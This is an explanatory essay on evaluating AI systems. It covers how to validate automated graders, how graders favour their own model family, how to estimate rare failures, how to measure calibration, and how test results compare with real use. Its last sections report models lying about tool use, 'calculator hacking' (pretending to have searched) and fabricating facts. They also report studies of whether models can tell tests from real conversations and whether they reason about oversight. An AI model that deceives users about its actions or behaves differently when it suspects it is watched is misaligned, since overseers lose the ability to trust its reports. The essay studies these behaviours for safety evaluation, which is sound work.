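The grader is an easily overlooked setting in the evaluation harness. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and some 48,000 marking criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' marks about as often as doctors agreed with one another. But Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the Inspect harness, uses the smaller GPT-4o mini unless the user chooses another grader. OpenAI's check on GPT-4.1 is little evidence that scores from this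 default grader are reliable, though the Inspect version includes a separate task for testing the grader.

### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its verdicts, and the evaluator compares their labels with those verdicts. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good outputs it passes.

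*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives enough detail to calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. People judged 72% of GPT-4o's answers correct. The grader rejected 97% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) but accepted only 85% of the correct ones (its specificity), because it rejected some that were vague. Its verdicts matched people's on 88.3% of answers, but it accepted only 62% of all answers, so it understated the model's accuracy by ten points.

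Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the grader and the people had kept their pass rates but assigned passes at random, they would still have agreed on 55.3% of answers. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The two people who labelled the answers reached 0.88 with each other.

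Comparing averages is a much weaker check. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, a job similar to the retailer's. People and the grader scored how well its replies kept to the source documents on a scale from 0 to 2. The people's average was 1.63 and the grader's was 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40, so they often disagreed about individual replies. For correctness, kappa was 0.14.

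Some graders do match people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in conversations, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its grader and human annotators, against 0.76 between pairs of annotators. With 90 labelled items, the gap could be due to chance. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the average from blinded human reviewers. When the same study tested whether a grader could replace an expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by models. The sample was small, but benchmarks have to mark answers written by models, and a grader validated on human essays may not be reliable on those.

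Automated graders can also be more consistent than people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026) compared model graders with examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. Three leading models had an agreement score of 0.77 with one another, compared with 0.36 among the examiners. The examiners' disagreement came from essays on which the marking scheme allowed two readings, and none of the 26 models in the study reproduced the minority reading. This consistency is valuable if the majority reading is right, but if it is wrong, there is no disagreement among the graders to warn of the error.

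A stricter way to validate the grader is to edit the transcripts and check whether its verdicts change when they should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends making some edits that alter the quality being graded and others that alter only the surface. The grader's verdict should change if the retailer reverses the decision in a correct reply, but not if the retailer only rewords the reply.

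### Errors that graders make

A grader may favour its own work. To measure this on tasks with objective answers, Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass if it had written the code itself as it was if an unrelated model had. This could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, so the researchers also compared code of similar difficulty. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups.

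On HealthBench, GPT-5 marked its own answers about 4 points out of 100 too high, and the small model Gemma 3 4B marked its own almost 11 points too high. The Llama models showed no such bias. The reference marks came from a vote of five models, not from doctors, so these figures are less certain than those for code. In another medical comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding who wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

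The bias extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, with no model judging its own. The study compared different judges on the same answers, because Qwen's strong apparent bias towards its family in a naive comparison was largely due to its better answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the others. The order of the answers had a larger effect, and swapping them reversed the winner in 55% of pairs. The models were fairly old and compressed, and newer ones may do better.

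The wording of the grading prompt can also change a safety score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a grading prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2 points. Most of the variation came from requests about copyright, where it is often debatable whether a reply does harm. DeepSeek still ranked as the least safe model under every version. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version is right.

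Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five graders reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The formula for effective sample size applies to graders as well as to test prompts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

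Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagree on some of the questions, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a milder version of the problem, with ten graders providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. They also found that the most accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

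Errors that a grader shares with the tested model are worse, because the grader passes the replies it should catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. If an evaluator uses one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models score too high as a result. A key written by people avoids this. The retailer should be wary of using the same model to write refund decisions and to mark them, since it may misread the policy the same way both times.

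### When failures are rare

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of a million transcripts. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, which is good by ordinary standards.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged transcripts, about 8%, are real failures. The failure rate based on the grader's flags is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 1.07% to 1.11%. Grading ten million transcripts would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centered near 1.09%.

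If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, a formula from disease screening recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders. With failures as the thing to detect, it is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089/0.89, which is 0.1%.

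The specificity is hard to know precisely enough. If it could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, the corrected rate runs from 0 to about 0.66%, so the million transcripts could contain anywhere from no failures to about 6,600. At 98.5% the formula gives a negative number, which means that false alarms alone could account for every flag. Sensitivity matters much less. If the specificity is exactly 99%, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% lowers the corrected rate only from 0.11% to 0.09%.

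Narrowing the interval here would take more human labels rather than more transcripts. Lee and colleagues show that once the number of graded transcripts is very large, the interval's width depends only on the human-labelled sample. About 1,500 human-labelled good outputs would narrow the estimate of specificity to that one-point range.

The evaluator could make better use of the same 1,500 labels. Reading 1,500 transcripts at random would turn up one or two failures, and if it turned up one, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.37%, which is tighter than the correction based on a million grades. Reading 1,500 random flagged transcripts instead would turn up about 124 real failures, from which the evaluator could estimate that all the flagged transcripts contain between 750 and 1,050 real failures. If the grader flags 80% to 100% of real failures, the overall rate is between 0.075%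 and 0.13%. So the grader is far more useful for choosing which transcripts people read, as in large automated searches, than for counting failures on its own.

The grader's sensitivity is still hard to measure, because only about one in 9,900 unflagged transcripts contains a failure. Adding known bad replies to the run would help, but they may be more obvious than real failures.

Rare failures also distort the usual measures of a grader's quality. This grader classifies 99.0% of the transcripts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. The grader's kappa is 0.15 on these million transcripts, but would be 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of failures and good outputs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and does not depend on how common failures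 are. The paper shows that the measured difference between two models' failure rates is the true difference multiplied by J, so a high J makes real differences easier to see.

For a rare harm, J is not enough either. A grader with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same J (0.89) as the grader in the example. It would flag about 100,000 of the million transcripts, and fewer than 1% of those would be real failures.

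### Combining human labels with automated grades

Evaluators can also use a small human-labelled sample to correct a large number of grades without estimating sensitivity and specificity at all. The method is called prediction-powered inference. In the simple form given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, it is

corrected rate = grader's rate on all the outputs − (grader's rate − human rate) on the labelled sample

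Suppose the grader fails 3.4% of the retailer's 40,000 replies. People then label 500 of those replies, chosen at random, and fail 16 (3.2%), while the grader fails 18 of the same 500 (3.6%). The grader's failure rate on the sample is 0.4 points too high, so subtracting 0.4 points from 3.4% gives a corrected rate of 3.0% for all 40,000 replies.

How much the automated grades add depends on how often the grader and the people disagree about individual replies. If they disagree on four of the 500 replies that people labeled, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either side. The human labels alone would give a margin of 1.5 points, and people would need to label about 1,700 replies to reach 0.8 without the grader. If they disagree on 14, the margin is again about 1.5 points, so the 40,000 automated grades add almost no precision.

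In that second case the grader errs nearly as often as the assistant does. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner et al., 2025) proves a general limit of this kind. As Kohli summarises it, if the grader is no more capable than the tested model, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to grade them.

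An evaluator can reduce the damage from a poor grader by giving its grades less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. The screening formula offers no such guarantee. When Lee and colleagues applied the formula to seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none was accurate enough to beat using the human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

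Both methods fail if the labelled sample differs from the rest of the data in a way that violates their assumptions. The screening formula assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, but it still works if the failure rate differs. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error is the same in both, which may not hold if the failure rate differs. Lee and colleagues prefer the screening formula for this reason.

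*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the screening formula ranks two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The screening formula, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at about 15 points.

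Correcting for a grader's errors can therefore leave evaluators more confident in a wrong result than if they had made no correction. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by labelling a fresh random sample of replies whenever it changes the assistant. Labelling only the replies that look suspicious would make the correction treat the grader's errors on those replies as typical. Developers need the same care when they use graders to forecast behaviour after release.

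### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to its own output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, covers three common sources. The first is the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, which measure how likely that wording was. That is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. The second is a percentage that the model states when asked. The third is how often the model's answers agree when an engineer asks the same question, for example, ten times. Agreement is a poor guide when the model makes the same mistake every time.

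*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated percentage is just generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. The paper favours a different kind of model, and its argument does not show how accurate the percentages are. The survey cites evidence that stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback.

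A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers. Suppose the retailer's assistant attaches a score to each of 1,000 refund decisions:

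| Confidence | Replies | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| 90% | 300 | 264 | 88% | 2 points | 0.6 |
| 70% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 921 | 92.1% | | 2.3 |

An expected calibration error as low as 2.3 points can coexist with badly calibrated scores for a small group of customers. Suppose that 30 of the 600 replies in the top row went to customers writing in Polish and only 15 of those were correct, while the other 570 replies included just three errors. The assistant would then report 99% confidence in decisions that are wrong half the time for these customers, and the table would not show it.

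The problem grows if the inputs change. If the retailer starts advertising in Poland and Polish messages rise from 5% to 40% of that row, accuracy in the row falls to about 80% while the confidence stays at 99%. Engineers often recalibrate scores by rescaling them to fit past results. But applying the same rescaling to every message would not separate the Polish messages from the rest, and it would be out of date as soon as the mix changed.

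Calibration also differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, giving every answer a confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy produces a calibration error of zero. If the assistant attached 92.1% to every reply, the scores would not help the retailer choose which ones to check. With the scores in the table, staff could check the 400 replies below 99% and catch 61 of the 79 errors. Of the 18 errors left, 15 would affect Polish customers.

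Researchers measure this second ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.714, so they would help a mathematician decide which problems to try first, but many individual predictions would mislead. The test was hard because the model had already left out every problem it rated below 50%.

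*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 private questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This score penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. Two models did better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, so a company that upgrades its model needs to measure calibration again. The human comparison involved only one person and multiple-choice questions, so it gives only limited support for trusting confidence scores on refund disputes.

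### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a safety claim

Even a perfectly calibrated score applies to only one answer. If the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month with well-calibrated 99% confidence in each decision, it will make about 100 mistakes a month. Given those scores, a claim that it makes fewer than 50 is almost certainly wrong.

Conversely, an assistant that is only 60% sure of its decisions could support a strong safety claim if it passes every doubtful case to a person who decides correctly. Whether that claim holds depends on the staff, the rule for passing cases on, and how much harm the remaining mistakes do. The assistant's score for a reply doesn't include any of these factors.

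## Comparing test results with what happens in use

To learn how well the refund assistant and the staff behind it serve customers, someone has to observe them working together and compare the outcome with what the tests predicted. Researchers have done this for medical advice, laboratory biology and, on a much larger scale, ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

### Medical advice, with and without a patient

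For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. (Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Each participant read about a patient, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

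The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their existing knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios to the models with no person involved, and ran 300 conversations in which another language model played the patient.

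| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% (± 5.5) | 57.3% (± 5.6) |
| Real person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Real person without one | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people chose what to do.

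The models had the medical knowledge, but most of it didn't make it into people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real people, partly because people left out information. Of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with a message that gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the person add more later. People then left roughly half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

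The models also made mistakes that a single exam question would not have exposed. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Existing tests did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Results with simulated patients were closer to those with real people than exam scores were, but still predicted them poorly. On scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people scored only two to three points higher on choosing an action, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are rough, with ten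 scenarios per model, but even the tops of their ranges are well below the ten points a perfect match would give. This is relevant to the retailer if it has a language model play the impatient customer.

Without the control group, nobody could tell whether the 43% reflected a failure of the chatbots or the difficulty of the scenarios. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points out that benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its faults), impact assessments and audits all lack a control group, so none can establish whether a system makes outcomes better or worse. It recommends pilots and randomised trials for that purpose.

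The trial still differed from real use, since the participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a printed description contains, and has a stronger reason to take the answer seriously. The models are also more than two years old. Newer ones might ask better questions and so recover some of the information people leave out, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for real users or only widen the gap between the two.

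A newer product has also done badly in a test without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Given 60 scenarios written by clinicians, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. But the test required a choice from a fixed list and did not allow clarifying questions, so the service may do better in normal use. Finding out would require another trial with real users.

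### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A model that answers such questions better than experts might enable a beginner to do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

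From June to August 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received a protocol or training on the equipment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

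Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

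People who had the models did slightly better on other measures. They did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that having the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore probably provide a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

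The size of the gap surprised the experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked a group of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. Their median forecast was that 27% of people with models would succeed. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded, which gives an upper 95% limit of about 13% and rules out the median forecast. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the result, with a median forecast of 40%. The superforecasters' median was 16%.

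Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. For one task, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better, so lack of effort is probably not the main reason.

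Another experiment suggests that the physical work matters a good deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners were given biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Those with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some benchmarks they beat experts. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, but the effect was large. A beginner can complete tasks like these by copying a model's answers, which isn't possible when the work involves handling living cells.

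The benchmarks overstated a product's usefulness in the medical trial and a danger here. A company that ignored the gap between test results and actual use would release a medical assistant too readily and might restrict a biology model too much.

METR's account, by a co-author of the trial, explains why the problem became pressing in 2025. When models did worse than experts on biology questions, a benchmark could help rule out the danger, because a model that lacks the knowledge is unlikely to pass it on. Once models beat the experts, a high score could not show whether the danger was real. The account also warns that a trial can underestimate the danger, since people may get better at using models and others may build tools around them. Hong and colleagues likewise advise against treating their result as a worst case.

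The models in the trial are now well over a year old. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expect, so even these revised figures could be too low.

Running more trials would help, but the main obstacle is time. This trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and METR puts the cost of one well-known biology benchmark at $2.9 million. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether results from the faster benchmarks still mean what people think they mean.

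### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers also need a method that fits into those few weeks. OpenAI has begun using deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to a representative sample of past real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method works and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

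The team starts by drawing users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that could identify anyone. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discards the current model's reply and everything after it. The new model then writes its own reply. An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet defined, and the team adds any that the audit finds to a list of known kinds.

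Next, they write a grading prompt for each item on the list and freeze it so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They can then check whether the audit missed anything important, whether each behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

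The retailer could do much the same before it changes models. It would take 400 of last month's refund conversations, cut each one off after a customer's message, and have the new model reply. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial may have been poor substitutes for real patients partly because they described their symptoms too well. A deployment simulation uses messages that real people wrote, which leave out whatever those people forgot to mention.

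### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. One rival forecast was based on "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its launch decisions. Another forecast was that nothing would change from the previous model.

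For prohibited content, 27 comparisons were possible between the simulation and the challenging prompts. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

That is a good result, but it somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't indicate the direction of change. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine, about what chance would produce. A developer can't consider only the large changes in advance, because it learns which ones they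 are only after release.

The forecast rates were usually fairly close to the rates seen in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour forecast at 10 per 100,000 replies would typically turn out to be between about 7 and 15. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, so the simulation can separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour very well. But the previous model's rates also do this, and the correlation would be the same if every forecast had been ten times lower.

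A forecast of no change is therefore harder to beat, and overall the simulation did not beat it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
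| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. In the last three rows, the simulation predicted that the rates would fall, but they rose.

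The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A service that sends a million replies a day would expect 17 cases a day and get 352. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its measured rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.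 The correction is encouraging, but forecasts for further models are needed to confirm that it worked.

Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures in the table come from this later set. Nobody could have tuned these forecasts to the results, but OpenAI did not have them when it released the model. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either rival.

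The team also found two errors in its registered figures, and correcting them made both rival methods stronger. On the corrected figures, the simulation predicted rates better than the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of prohibited content. An average advantage this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they found and corrected the errors after seeing the outcomes.

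### From coverage to sample size

A random sample of real conversations, unlike the retailer's grid of 120 cells, doesn't require anyone to list the risks first. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a parcel delivered to a neighbour, a sample of 100,000 will include about 100 such conversations, even if no engineer thought to test for them.

Williams and colleagues describe this as turning most of the coverage problem into two other problems. The sample must be large enough to contain the failure, and a person or program must recognise it. More computing power allows larger samples, so more automated testing does provide more evidence here.

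It is harder to guarantee that the audit will recognise a failure. From a sample of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, and very rarely fewer than ten. But the conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit picked out calculator hacking when applied retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and the team already knew about it.

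Another weakness is that Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade both the simulated replies and the real ones. If the grader misses half of all invented facts both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be. The comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't detect errors the grader makes in both. Detecting several of the behaviours also depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, which future models may do less.

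The sample also leaves out a good deal of real use: business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The excluded users may well behave differently from the rest. Past conversations can't include uses that do not exist yet.

How a model is used changes even when the model stays the same. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from the most recent conversations, which they had not done for their own forecasts.

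Finally, the simulation produces only one reply. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, presumably because the listed behaviours are mostly visible in a single reply. The failures in the Oxford trial, however, arose over whole conversations and in what people decided afterwards. A simulation that ended with the model's reply would have recorded a correct suggestion of meningitis as a success, even if the user then ignored it.

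### Conversations that do not look like tests

Since the messages come from real users, they give a model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. For traditional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

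They also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those samples. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

The classification result is stronger evidence than the low rate of such remarks, because a model that can't tell simulated conversations from real ones when asked directly probably isn't doing so without saying it. But the result applies only to ordinary chat. A reply under the forum post for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, and that this happens in real use as well as in simulation.

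### When the model can act

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent that can read files, run programs and send messages, because the result of each action depends on the state of a system that has since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live system could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it. Guessing would give 50%.

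Since GPT-5.4 also generated the responses, it may have missed its own mistakes. It is more reassuring that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. This result is a check on the simulated tools, but forecasting a different model's behaviour is harder because that model may use the tools in new ways.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler system for customer-service agents. It can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and it caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up before customers encountered them. Any tool that would change something returns a made-up response in the right format, so the system doesn't test the real database, its delays or any lasting effects. A system like this could catch the retailer's assistant looking up the wrong order, but it would not reveal that the order database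 is missing some delivery dates or that the payment system sometimes issues the same refund twice.

### What outsiders can do

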